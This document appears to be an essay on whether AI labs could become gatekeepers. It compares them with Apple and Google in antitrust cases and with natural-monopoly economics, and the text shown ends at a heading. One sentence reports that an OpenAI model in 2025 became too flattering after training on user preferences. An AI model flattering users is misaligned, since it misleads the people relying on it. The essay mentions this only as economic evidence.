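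The example of the lawyers leaves out who supplies them. If Meta provided everyone's lawyer, nobody would have an advantage over a neighbour, but Meta would have great power over everyone. Zuckerberg plans for billions of people to use personal agents from Meta, which would give Meta the kind of control over access to customers that people fear OpenAI having. Matt Lane of the campaign group Fight for the Future made a similar objection. He agreed with Zuckerberg about open models but said only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models, as Chan and Ortutay report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026).

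Meta's recent conduct also weakens the argument. By July it had stopped releasing its best models openly and was selling access to them, as its rivals do. The day Zuckerberg's essay came out, Meta released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release the weights of a version of its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. The essay also defends distillation, which would mostly help companies whose models are behind.

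Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also warned about concentration of power. According to Big Technology, he said in July that he wanted to put AI in everyone's hands and that "concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing". In an August interview he worried that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI. He thought fear of losing control over AI might bring this about, because frightened people would give up liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, takes this as a jab at Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants governments to have stronger powers over dangerous models.

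Altman's warning is less of an admission against his own interest than it first appears. It does OpenAI little harm, since the company's most powerful models remain closed, and it makes Anthropic look like the company that wants control. His July remark is more useful because he was rejecting the idea that labs should keep their best models for themselves. If OpenAI later keeps its best models for itself, its customers can hold him to what he said.

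### Why investors own shares in companies they fear

WIRED counted about 90 investors with stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, using PitchBook data. The group, which includes Sequoia Capital, Greylock and Founders Fund, made up about 42% of OpenAI's investors and a third of Anthropic's. The true number may be higher, because private investments are hard to trace. Venture firms traditionally avoided backing direct rivals because each company might tell them secrets or want their advice. PitchBook's Kyle Stanford told WIRED that this matters less when each investor owns only a tiny part of an enormous company.

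Casado gave Hammond the clearest reason for owning companies on both sides. He said his firm needs "exposure to every potential outcome", including one in which the large labs take 80% of the value and one in which most of it goes to applications and smaller models. Suppose a fund puts $50 million into companies like Halden and $50 million into the labs. If the labs take over those companies' markets, the first investment may be worth nothing, but the second might grow to $200 million. The fund's managers could sincerely warn Halden about the labs and still make a good profit from their investment in the labs.

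Sound Ventures, which has stakes in both labs, turned $435 million into an Anthropic stake worth $7 billion, a sixteenfold gain, according to Fortune. Gains like this give shareholders a reason to talk up the labs' dominance, since buyers will pay more for shares in a company they think no competitor can catch.

Tom Nicholas, a historian of venture capital at Harvard, thinks the overlap among the labs' investors shows that few of them are convinced one lab will win everything. He is probably right, but the overlap is also consistent with investors believing that two labs will. One venture capitalist asked WIRED, "Why wouldn't you want to be in both Pepsi and Coke?" Those two companies have shared most of their market for decades, and both have made a lot of money.

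A few firms backed OpenAI or Anthropic but not both. Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital chose OpenAI, while Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst chose Anthropic. Menlo's Matt Murphy said his firm doesn't support direct competitors and so had never considered investing in OpenAI. A firm that chose one lab might be happy to see the other in trouble with regulators, but rules against both would hurt it more than they would hurt an investor with many other investments.

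### Investors who think the fear is exaggerated

Fritjofsson and Sellers say the labs won't kill software. They expect very few customers to bother writing their own programs with AI, at least for now. They expect the companies at risk to be those with no brand, no special data and nothing that makes customers reluctant to leave. They cite figures from the payments company Stripe, which show the top 100 AI companies growing from $1 million to $30 million in annual revenue five times faster than earlier software companies did. These figures cover only the most successful companies, so they are weak evidence about the average startup. Fritjofsson and Sellers both work for Creandum, a venture firm that backs young companies and needs founders to keep starting them.

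Paul Monasterio, who runs the insurance software company Kalepa, argued after Anthropic's listing that AI companies with no real edge should expect to lose (*After Anthropic, AI's low-calorie growth is over*, 2026). On this view, a startup's failure may show only that its product was weak, not that a lab abused its power.

Casado's firm, a16z, has also argued that the labs' reach is limited. In May it noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were putting billions into joint ventures to send people into customers' businesses and make AI work there. It reasoned that the labs would hardly do this if they expected the next model to solve every problem by itself. That's a fair point about the near future, but a lab that learns how its customers work may also find it easier to replace the software they buy from others.

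Casado sounded calmer with Hammond than he did on X. He said that a model stays relevant for only three to six months and that a team with enough money can build one without much difficulty. He expected investors to stop supplying cheap money in perhaps two years, or perhaps six, and the labs' growth to slow sharply. The value would then move to applications and smaller models. He still expected the labs to be entrenched, with strong brands and a firm hold on large business customers. Many people would describe Apple in roughly the same way, so much of the fear of concentrated power would remain even if his optimistic forecast came true.

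### How much weight the testimony can bear

Nearly everyone who warns about the labs would gain if customers trusted the labs less, but this doesn't make the warnings false. A company that depends on a lab knows more about that dependence than most outsiders do, and informed witnesses with no stake are hard to find. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because many of them have the same interest. Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face all benefit if models become cheap and easy to replace.

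Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told Nolan that he was seeing companies move from frontier labs to open models to save money and to better understand what they were using. Amazon earns money when customers run open models in its cloud, but it also owns a large part of Anthropic, which loses those sales. His remark is some evidence that customers can leave frontier labs, and it deserves more weight because it cuts partly against Amazon's interest.

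The forecasts have a poor record. In March 2025 Nadella said models were "getting commoditized", or becoming interchangeable. Fifteen months later he feared that a few models would take everything. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of a small number of AI systems* attributes the change to commoditisation moving more slowly than he had hoped. Delangue said in 2025 that the bubble in large language models was close to bursting. An Axios columnist suggested early that year that DeepSeek's cheap Chinese model could be an "extinction-level event" for venture firms that had bet everything on the labs, and has since admitted that the labs' revenues grew massively instead. These forecasts all underestimated the labs. The fears of 2026 could overestimate them, since they come from people who had just watched two companies grow very fast.

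First-hand accounts are more reliable than forecasts but harder to generalise from. Leehealey knows what Strike48 paid, and Anthropic could contradict him if he were wrong. Karp's claim about livid customers rests on private conversations, and Palantir is more likely than most companies to hear from people unhappy with the labs. The founders who emailed Techstrong.ai were also self-selected, since those with no complaint had less reason to write.

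Usage figures avoid some of this, because they record what companies do. Vercel, which runs a service that sends developers' requests to many different models, says open models account for 29% of the traffic. But developers who sign up for such a service already want to be able to switch, so the figure doesn't measure how many companies would find it hard to leave a lab. Open models are also cheap, so their share of spending is probably smaller than their share of traffic.

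A good survey of how much founders or business buyers depend on their AI suppliers would choose respondents at random from all paying API customers, including companies that have since closed. Its sponsor should not sell models or tools for switching between them. The survey should ask what each company did the last time its supplier raised a price or withdrew a model, how long any switch took, and what it cost. Asking founders whether they feel dependent would be much less useful, because a founder could honestly say yes and still be able to change supplier within a month.

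## What courts and regulators found about Apple and Google

The evidence about Apple and Google is much better than the evidence about the labs, because judges could test the claims against the two companies. Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, had something to gain when it sued them in August 2020, as do most people who warn about the labs. But the judges made the companies hand over internal emails and financial records, and executives and economists had to answer questions under oath.

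### How Apple controls what runs on an iPhone

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard Epic's case against Apple without a jury. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021), she described how Apple uses technology and contracts to control which apps people can install. An iPhone will not run an app unless Apple has given the developer a digital certificate. To distribute an app, a developer must also sign a 79-page agreement, which Apple hardly ever negotiates. The agreement lets Apple accept or reject apps "in its sole discretion" and forbids developers from offering them to iPhone owners except through Apple.

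Apple's reviewers check each app and every update against guidelines that Apple can rewrite at any time. If Halden made an iPhone version of its lease reader, it would need Apple's approval even to fix a bug. The answer would probably come quickly, since Apple said it completed 96% of reviews within a day. Gonzalez Rogers thought many of the rules were reasonable, including the ban on malicious apps and the requirement to get users' consent before collecting their data.

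But Apple has also used its rules to keep out a whole type of business, cloud gaming. Microsoft, Nvidia and Google each wanted to offer an app that streamed many games from remote servers, and Apple rejected all three. In September 2020 it changed its guidelines to allow such services if they submitted every game as a separate app, a rule that doesn't apply to apps that stream films or music. None of the three companies did so.

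Apple takes 30% of what customers pay for apps and for digital goods inside them, such as costumes for Fortnite characters. Since late 2020 it has taken 15% from developers who make less than $1 million. Halden takes in $600,000 a year, so Apple would keep $7.50 of each $50 subscription a shopkeeper bought in the app, in addition to the $15 that goes to the lab. Apple takes nothing from sales of physical goods, and most apps are free.

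Apple chose the 30% rate in 2008 without working out what the store would cost to run. Its executives saw the rate as generous, because distributing boxed software cost 40% to 50%. An accounting expert for Epic calculated that the App Store's operating margin was over 75% in 2018 and 2019. Apple disputed the method, but its own finance staff had reached similar figures, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted the estimate. Apple cut its rate on second-year subscriptions when several large developers stopped selling subscriptions in their iPhone apps, but she found that little else besides legal action seemed to make Apple reconsider its prices.

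Developers could avoid the commission by selling on their own websites, but Apple's steering rules stopped them from telling customers about this option. Apps could not include a button or link to another way to pay, and developers could not mention one in emails to addresses collected through the app. Down Dog, a fitness app, sold cheaper subscriptions on its website. About 90% of its Android customers bought there, but only half of its iPhone customers did. The two groups may differ in other ways, but such a large gap is good evidence that the steering rules reduced sales on the website.

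### Why Apple won most of the case

Apple's market share depends heavily on how one defines the market. Epic argued that iPhone apps were a market by themselves, which would have automatically made Apple a monopolist. Apple wanted to count all video games, including those on consoles and computers. Judge Gonzalez Rogers chose game transactions on mobile devices, where Apple's share was over 55%. Apple's share of the world smartphone market in 2020 was 15%.

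She did not find Apple a monopolist under federal or state antitrust law. Apple's 55% market share and very high profits weren't enough by themselves, because, as she put it, "Success is not illegal." Epic had not shown, for example, that Apple's conduct reduced innovation. She added that Epic had failed to prove its case, but that proving one was not impossible.

Epic also failed to prove that Apple had locked its customers in, although some emails suggested it had. In 2013 Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, asked who would buy a Samsung phone if they already had apps and films from Apple and would have to spend hundreds more to replace them. Only about 2% of iPhone users moved to Android each year. But Epic's economist had not surveyed any of them or measured what switching would cost, and a survey by Google found that 64% of iPhone users would stay simply because they preferred Apple's system.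 A low rate of switching could mean that customers are trapped or that they are happy, and the same uncertainty applies to any AI lab that keeps its customers.

Fortnite's removal gave the court rare evidence of how much a developer loses when a gatekeeper removes its app. On 13 August 2020 Epic switched on a payment system that it had hidden in the game, and Apple removed the game within hours. Epic's expert studied people who played only on Apple devices and found that they moved about 31% of their spending to other machines. Apple's expert also counted people who already played on a console or computer, and found that Epic kept 81% to 88% of its revenue from players on Apple devices. Gonzalez Rogers called the data mixed. Epic was better placed than most developers to keep its revenue, because many of its players owned another machine that could run the game.

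The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the result in 2023. According to 9to5Mac, it held that Gonzalez Rogers had made legal errors, including in how she defined the market, but that these were harmless. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that she had accepted Apple's reasons for its closed system as genuine, and that Epic had not proved a less restrictive system would work equally well. The American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger enforcement, was disappointed that the ruling affirmed a demanding standard for treating one company's product as a market. A startup that accused a lab of monopolising access to its own model would probably have to meet the same standard.

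Gonzalez Rogers held that Apple's steering rules broke California's Unfair Competition Law by hiding information that customers needed to choose. The law covers conduct that threatens to become an antitrust violation, even if it has not become one yet. She ordered Apple to let developers throughout the US include buttons and links to other ways to pay.

### How Apple responded to the order

Apple allowed the links but made them nearly worthless, as the Ninth Circuit described in a December 2025 opinion included in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026). Apple had considered either charging nothing on purchases through links while restricting how the links looked, or charging 27% and lifting most of the restrictions. It ultimately charged 27% and imposed the restrictions. IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth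 Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026) gives the range as 12% to 27%, so some developers paid less.

If a customer followed a link from an app and spent $100 on the developer's website, Apple would take $27. Processing the payment would cost the developer more than $3, so the total would exceed Apple's usual $30 commission. The link could not look like a button, its wording had to follow one of five templates, and anyone who tapped it saw a warning about leaving the App Store. Apple had calculated how many customers would have to give up along the way before linking lost developers money. At a court hearing in May 2024, Apple had no evidence that any large developer was willing to use the links on these terms.

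Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in contempt of court in April 2025, and the Ninth Circuit agreed that Apple had acted in bad faith. But it thought her complete ban on commissions for these purchases went too far and told her to reconsider it. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) shows that the justices agreed in June to consider one of Apple's questions and will hear argument on 11 January 2027.

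### How Google kept control of an open system

People with Android phones can install apps from a website or a rival store, so Google could not simply shut Epic out. Starting in 2018, Epic offered Fortnite on its own website and through Samsung's store. After two years, it concluded that the Google Play store was "the only hope" it had of reaching users, according to the appeals court opinion that Google (2025) attached to its petition to the Supreme Court.

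JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit affirms antitrust verdict against Google as Epic Games prevails* reports that Epic blamed Android's default settings, its security prompts, and Google's agreements with phone makers. Someone who only wants to play a game may give up at the second warning about unsafe software. The news article *Third-party app stores coming to Google Play next week* reports that Google also discouraged phone makers from promoting or preinstalling rival stores, and tried to hide this.

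A jury found in December 2023 that Google's app store was an illegal monopoly. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in July 2025 (*Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, 2025).

Google lost to Epic and Apple mostly won, even though Apple's system is more closed. The appeals judges reasoned that the two cases could involve different markets, because Apple makes the iPhone and its software together, whereas Google licenses Android to other companies. Google's licensing also gave a jury agreements with phone makers to examine, while Apple had no outside phone makers to restrict. The outcomes are therefore a poor guide to which company has more power over developers. Apple probably has more, since Epic could at least try to reach Android users without Google Play.

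In October 2025, the Supreme Court refused to block the trial judge's order that Google open up its app store, Fortune (2025) reported. Epic and Google announced a settlement the next month, but by July 2026 they had withdrawn their joint request to change the order. The rest of the settlement, including lower fees, is still in place, according to MacRumors (2026).

### Paying to be the default

Google protected its position in search by paying to be the default search engine. Searches typed into the address bar of the iPhone's browser go to Google unless the owner has changed the settings, and Google gives Apple a share of the revenue from the ads next to the results. It has similar deals with phone makers, mobile networks and the makers of other browsers. The trade publication PPC Land puts Google's spending on exclusive deals at more than $26 billion a year, and the news agency UNB reports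 that Apple alone gets more than $20 billion.

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over these deals in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He put its share of US searches at about 89% overall and 95% on mobile devices. The deals covered roughly half of all US searches.

Anyone can change the default search engine in a minute, but many people never do. Mehta found that this kept rivals weak. A search engine improves by recording what people type and which results they click on, so a rival with few users has less data to improve with and gives worse results. It then earns too little from advertising to outbid Google for the default.

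Google argued that people use its search engine because it is the best. Judge Mehta agreed that it was the best but still ruled that Google's exclusive deals were illegal. PPC Land reported that in 2026 Google asked an appeals court to throw out the entire judgment, including an order to share some of what it had spent two decades and billions of dollars building.

The payments also show that a company can dominate one market and still depend on a gatekeeper in another. Google handled about 90% of US searches, yet it paid Apple more than $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on Apple's devices. Part of that money bought protection from rivals, so access alone was worth less than the full amount. Still, the payments support the fear that whoever controls people's AI agents could charge other companies for access to them.

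Mehta has since banned exclusive contracts for several Google products, including its Gemini AI app, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*. He did not make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed in February, seeking stronger remedies, according to Bloomberg's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). The court had not yet set a date for argument when the Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on 21 October.

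### The US and European cases against Apple

The Justice Department and a group of states are suing Apple too. According to a summary by the law firm Mintz (2025), they accuse Apple of making it hard to switch to another kind of phone, limiting what other companies' smartwatches can do, and holding back streaming services and rival digital wallets. Apple sells its own watch and runs its own wallet. If the accusations are true, Apple is self-preferencing, which means favouring its own products over those of companies that depend on its platform.

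The government has not proved any of this yet. Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss the case in June 2025, but at that stage a judge decides only whether the accusations, if true, would be enough to support the case. The government puts Apple's share of the smartphone market at more than 65%, counting only US revenue. Apple disputes the calculation. PYMNTS reports that the two sides have discussed a settlement and that no trial is likely before 2027. Apple has since asked for more time, and the government opposed the request in September, according to MLex's *Delays in Apple monopolization suit an 'acute concern,' US DOJ, states say* (2026).

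In Europe, regulators can act without proving that a company is a monopolist. Under the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission designates certain large platforms as gatekeepers and tells them what they must allow. A company qualifies if it has a significant effect on the European market, runs a service that is an important gateway between businesses and users, and holds an entrenched and durable position. The Commission designated Apple in September 2023 because of the App Store and the iPhone's operating system, but decided not to include iMessage, Apple's messaging service. The EU's General Court rejected Apple's challenge in July 2026, as SCL's *General Court backs Apple gatekeeper designation under the DMA* (2026) reports.

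The European Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 over its steering rules, which govern how developers direct customers to offers outside the App Store. The Digital Markets Act requires Apple to let developers tell customers, free of charge, about such offers, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Commission closed a separate investigation into whether iPhone owners could easily change their default settings and browser, but made a preliminary finding on Apple's contract terms for alternative apps, according to SCL's *European Commission issues Apple with fine under Digital Markets Act* (2025).

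Apple appealed the fine in July 2025. MacRumors' *Apple Challenges 'Unprecedented' €500M EU Fine Over App Store Steering Rules* (2025) quotes the company's complaint that the Commission was "mandating how we run our store". There seems to have been no ruling by early December 2026. Still, a judge in California and officials in Brussels objected to the same practice under very different laws. Their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among Apple's competitors would be.

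### What Apple and Google say in their defence

Apple's main defence is that its customers want a closed system. Apple checks apps before people install them, which keeps out some malicious software and makes developers treat personal data more carefully. Gonzalez Rogers found evidence that customers value this. Even Tim Sweeney, Epic's founder, uses an iPhone and admitted in court that he thought Apple's approach to privacy was better than Google's. If courts forced Apple to open the iPhone, people who prefer a closed phone might lose that choice.

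This is a serious argument for app review but a much weaker one for the steering rules. Apple warns that it can't vouch for payments on other websites. But it doesn't require its own payment system when someone orders a takeaway meal on an iPhone, because its commission covers only digital goods.

Apple also argues that the commission pays for its investment. Epic offered no evidence against Apple's claim that its early tools for developers were difficult and expensive to build, and Apple holds more than a thousand patents on the iPhone's wider system. That investment justifies some commission, but Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had never connected the 30% rate to the value of its inventions.

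The two phone systems also compete with each other. MacRumors' *DOJ's iPhone Monopoly Case Against Apple Moves Forward* (2025) reports that Apple has denied having a monopoly over US smartphones. As many as 26% of smartphone buyers, but only 7% of iPhone users, change systems when they replace their phone. Google also copied Apple's lower commission for small developers, which suggests that the companies watch each other.

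But competition for phone buyers may do little for developers, because few people choose a phone based on what its maker charges game companies. Most developers multi-home, or use several competing suppliers at once, but this gives them little bargaining power over Apple because Google Play can't reach people who own only an iPhone. On personal computers, where stores compete for developers more directly, the game store Steam charged 30% for years, then cut its rate to 20% just before Epic opened a rival store that charged 12%. This is good evidence that Apple's commission would fall if other stores could open on the iPhone.

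### The comparison with Microsoft

Some observers prefer to compare the labs with Microsoft in the 1990s. Windows ran more than 90% of personal computers, but anyone could sell a Windows program without getting Microsoft's approval or paying it a commission. Microsoft's power came from the programs other companies had written for Windows, which gave people a reason not to buy another operating system.

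Netscape's web browser threatened Microsoft's Windows monopoly because programs written for the browser might run on any computer. Microsoft therefore used its contracts with computer makers and internet providers to limit Netscape's distribution, and gave away its own browser. A federal appeals court held in 2001 that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly, but it threw out an order to break up the company.

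In some respects the labs are more like Microsoft than Apple. They sell something that other companies build on and also make products that compete with those companies. Software that lets Halden swap one model for another could threaten a lab much as Netscape threatened Microsoft. The main difference is that Microsoft had an overwhelming share of its market, and no lab has one.

### Five conditions for a gatekeeper

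The Digital Markets Act looks mainly at a platform's importance and how long its position is likely to last. The court records add detail about what gives a gatekeeper power over the companies that depend on it. Together they suggest five conditions:

1. Other companies can hardly reach customers, or get an essential input, without it. Apple meets this condition almost completely for apps on the iPhone. Google Play seems to have met it in practice, since Epic spent two years trying to do without it.
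2. Leaving is costly. A developer that leaves the App Store loses most customers who own only an iPhone. The cost varies, as Epic's console players show, and Gonzalez Rogers wanted measurements of switching costs rather than executives' emails about them.
3. It can change the terms alone. The best example is Apple's 27% fee, which it introduced while a court was ordering it to give developers more freedom. If a company has to bargain over its terms, as Google does with Apple over search, it has less of this power.
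4. It competes with the companies that depend on it. The evidence for this condition is thinner. Apple kept out game-streaming services that could have competed with its store, but no court has yet ruled on the US government's accusations about watches and wallets.
5. Its position lasts. Apple kept its standard commission at 30% for more than a decade while earning margins above 70%, which strong competition would probably have reduced. Gonzalez Rogers thought rivals still faced fairly high barriers in 2021 but might find it easier to enter later.

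These conditions describe power, not illegality. Apple met most of them, and Epic still lost its federal antitrust claims.

The conditions also matter much more in combination. A supermarket chain sells its own jam next to other companies' jam and can change its terms when it likes, but a jam maker can usually sell through another chain. A toll road company that runs no lorries doesn't compete with haulage companies, but it can still overcharge them if there is no other route. If it bought a haulage company, it would also have a reason to keep the others off the road.

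## What economic theory predicts about AI labs as gatekeepers

Much of the argument about AI labs is a forecast, because they have a far shorter record than Apple and Google. The theory of natural monopoly helps predict how many labs the market can support, and the theory of foreclosure helps predict when a lab would profit from treating a company like Halden badly.

### Why one lab could be cheaper than two

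Economists define a natural monopoly by comparing what one firm would spend with what two would. If C(a) is the cost of serving *a* users and C(b) is the cost of serving *b* users, the condition is

C(a + b) < C(a) + C(b)

and it has to hold however two firms might divide the users.

Suppose that developing a model costs a lab $1.2 billion a year and that serving each user costs another $5 a month. One lab with 100 million users spends $7.2 billion a year, or $6 a month for each user. If two labs split those users evenly, they spend a total of $8.4 billion, or $7 a month for each user. The extra $1.2 billion pays for developing a second model. A newcomer with 10 million users would spend $15 a month on each, so it could match the leader's price only by losing money.

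*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates competition in such a market with a factory that could make all the world's ping-pong balls. If a second firm built another factory, competition would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, and neither firm would recover what it spent on its factory. Two labs with identical models would likewise undercut each other until the price was close to $5, and each would lose $1.2 billion a year until one gave up or made its product different. Cheap, interchangeable models are therefore weak evidence that the market will stay competitive, because a price war may lead to a monopoly.

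Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman take a similar view of machine learning in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk of the research organisation RAND set out a fuller test in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024). They look for economies of scale, where one investment serves many users, and economies of scope, where it serves several products. They also consider whether rival products are much alike, whether a firm could recover its investment if it left the market, and whether a product becomes more useful as more people use it. The costs of large AI models fit those of a natural monopoly fairly well. RAND classes training, data and research as fixed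 costs, and the computing that answers users' requests as a less significant variable cost. It also expects higher barriers to entry where large developers combine with the owners of computing.

Goldstein and Salib object that RAND's study, like most others, came before labs learned to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps, and before the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how cheaply a follower could catch up. According to the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, RAND wrote in a later paper that a single monopoly over all AI is less likely than many critics fear, but that there is a risk of power concentrating within segments such as medical or legal AI. If this second-hand account is accurate, Halden could face a dominant supplier of legal AI even in a market with several labs.

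### What limits the advantage of size

The saving per user from having only one lab shrinks as the market grows. With a billion users, one lab in the example would spend $5.10 a month on each, and two labs would spend $5.20. The market would still meet the definition of a natural monopoly, but most users would pay an extra ten cents a month for a choice of supplier.

Goldstein and Salib think the real market already looks like this. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the yearly cost of answering ChatGPT's users at around $5 billion, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. But a lab has to recover more than the cost of one training run. An Epoch AI analysis cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) found that final training runs make up less than half of labs' spending on computing for research and development. INET's *Neural Network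 Effects* adds that competition for a small pool of researchers drives up labs' costs.

Development costs are also rising, so the number of labs depends on whether the market grows faster than costs do. According to a summary of *Concentrating Intelligence*, an update of their 2023 paper, Korinek and Vipra think a market of any given size can support fewer and fewer labs, though market growth offsets this.

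A shortage of computing power can make two labs cheaper than one. Suppose the first lab has enough chips for 60 million users, and each user beyond that costs $9 a month to serve instead of $5. Serving all 100 million would cost it $9.1 billion a year, while two labs with enough chips of their own would still spend $8.4 billion. Two labs are cheaper only if the second has chips that the first can't use. If both bid for the same scarce chips, the second lab pays the higher price too.

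The cost condition also assumes that customers don't care whose model they get. Goldstein and Salib point out that one model may be better at coding and another at mathematics, and some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's. Many customers may therefore pay for two models, so two labs could survive even if one could serve the whole market at lower cost.

Followers can catch up for much less than the leader spent. DeepSeek's V3 model, trained in late 2024 for just over $5 million, performed far better than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of the research that made such cheap training possible, but Goldstein and Salib argue that others can now reuse that research. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months, falling to an eighth in two years.

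A follower may not need to match the leader's computing, because a model's ability rises slowly with the computing used to train it. If errors fell with the 0.1 power of computing, for example, a rival that used a tenth as much would make only about 26% more errors. Distillation, which means training on the outputs of the leader's model, helps followers further. It also gives the leader a reason to keep its best model off the API, since rivals can't easily copy a model without querying it.

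Short model lifetimes have opposing effects on concentration. A $1.2 billion model that stays useful for three years costs $400 million a year, but if it lasts only six months, the lab has to spend $2.4 billion a year, which favours labs with a lot of money. On the other hand, customers reconsider their choice each time a better model comes out, so a rival that missed one generation can win them back with the next.

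Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations* makes unprofitable entry a second condition for natural monopoly, because a cost advantage doesn't protect a monopolist if newcomers can still make money. A failed AI lab could stop renting chips, but it could not sell an outdated model for much, so entry is risky. Newcomers are still a real threat. Goldstein and Salib recall that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, before OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

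They also think the present degree of concentration may be close to ideal. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which suggests that firms innovate most when they face some competition but can still profit from an invention. A leading lab can charge more for a few months, which rewards it for investing, and then followers bring the price down. That's a good argument about prices over several years, but it would be less comforting to Halden, because if the same two labs took turns holding a six-month lead, Halden would always be buying the best model from one of them.

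The labs could be powerful even in a competitive market. Goldstein and Salib imagine that in 2045 four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep 1% of it as profit. Competition would keep them from overcharging, but they would have automated about 6% of the world economy, and Goldstein and Salib accept that they would be immensely powerful.

### Forces that could widen a lead

AI labs may benefit from the same feedback loop that helped Google in search, because users' questions and corrections can improve a model and so attract more users. The analyst Ben Thompson considers this data the most powerful thing a frontier lab can add, after computing power. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), he cites an estimate that a $200 subscription buys $8,000 of Claude usage, or $14,000 of usage of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Thompson thinks the labs offer such discounts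 partly to see how people work. As he notes, they also want to win customers, so the discounts don't measure the value of the data alone.

Goldstein and Salib call user data "to a first approximation, irrelevant". Labs now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the lab strengthens whatever produced the right answers. This requires hard problems with answers that a computer can check, and those are scarce. Training too much on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models became too flattering.

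The disagreement probably arises from differences between tasks. A computer can check a proof or run code, but nobody has an automatic test for whether a lease is unfair to a small shopkeeper. That makes Halden's corrections valuable, and a lab that could learn from them might gain a lasting advantage in legal work but almost none in mathematics. Even in legal work, the effect would be weaker than in social media, where every new member gives the others someone else to talk to.

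Models can also help build their successors. Korinek and Vipra call this an "intelligence feedback loop" and warn that it "would cause first-mover advantages to snowball". Suppose one lab is six months ahead and its model speeds up its research by 50%, while the follower's model provides a 25% speedup. In a year the leader does 18 months' worth of work and the follower does 15, so the lead grows to nine months. This lead could grow even if the lab sold nothing, whereas a data advantage depends on having customers.

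The lead might not grow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if ideas leak to the follower through publications, distillation and staff who change jobs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) simulates several such cases. When closed labs competed and shared little, the gains stayed inside each company, and the first lab reached artificial general intelligence at 10.4 on the simulation's time scale and superintelligence at 16.5. In a scenario of global competition, the first developer reached them at 9.0 and 13.4. Secrecy could therefore concentrate the gains from self-improvement while slowing the field down. But the values for how much models speed up research and how quickly progress gets harder were not measured directly. They were chosen to produce different kinds of outcome, so the simulation shows what could happen but not how likely it is.

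In *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* (Noahpinion, 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith gives a different reason to expect lasting profits. He argues that because cybersecurity is a contest, defenders need a model at least as good as the attackers', so neither side can save money by using a weaker one. He expects the same in financial trading, litigation, fraud prevention and competitive advertising.

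For example, suppose two companies are fighting over $10 million in court, and each has an even chance of winning if their models are equally good. If a better model would raise one side's chance to 60%, it is worth up to $1 million to that side, and the other side would pay just as much to prevent that loss. Both buy it, their chances return to 50%, and the lab earns up to $2 million. In most markets, customers stop paying for improvements once a product is good enough, but in a contest there is no such point because each side needs to be better than the other.

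Even Halden's work is partly a contest with landlords' lawyers. If they used the best model to write clauses that weaker models misread, Halden could no longer save money by using last year's model. This would undermine much of the reassurance Goldstein and Salib find in cheap followers.

A contest makes customers pay for the best model, but this enriches a lab only if no other lab has one as good. Two labs with equal models would have to compete on price for the litigants' business. Smith himself once wondered whether AI would become a low-margin business like airlines, and he still thinks followers may catch up if progress slows.

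### Why labs move into applications

Thompson sees a danger that the labs will never recover their costs. They have lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models. Developers of open models, most of them Chinese, then distil those models and offer the results cheaply. If models become interchangeable, the profit goes to other companies. At present it goes to the makers of chips and memory, because computing is scarce. Once there is enough computing, Thompson expects it to go to whoever owns "the user touchpoint", the product that the customer opens.

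If four labs sold equally good models, Halden could bargain the price down to much less than $15 a month for each shopkeeper. The shopkeepers might still pay Halden $50, because they know the product and keep their old leases in it. A lab would therefore have a reason to sell its own lease reader, for which it could collect the whole $50.

Brookings agrees with Raghuram, Casado's colleague at a16z, that the cost of AI pushes labs into applications. It cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI products need to bring in $650 billion a year for investors to earn 10% on a projected $5 trillion of infrastructure. This explains the pressure from investors, but a lab's need for money doesn't make shopkeepers prefer its lease reader. The difference between $15 and $50 would tempt even a lab with no debts to repay.

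Commoditisation gives labs a strong reason to enter Halden's market, but interchangeable models also let Halden leave a lab that treats it badly. A lab is most dangerous to Halden when it earns much more from its own application than from its API and its model is either better than the others or hard to replace. Goldstein and Salib don't resolve this tension, because they set aside what happens when the same company sells both models and applications.

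### A formal model of foreclosure

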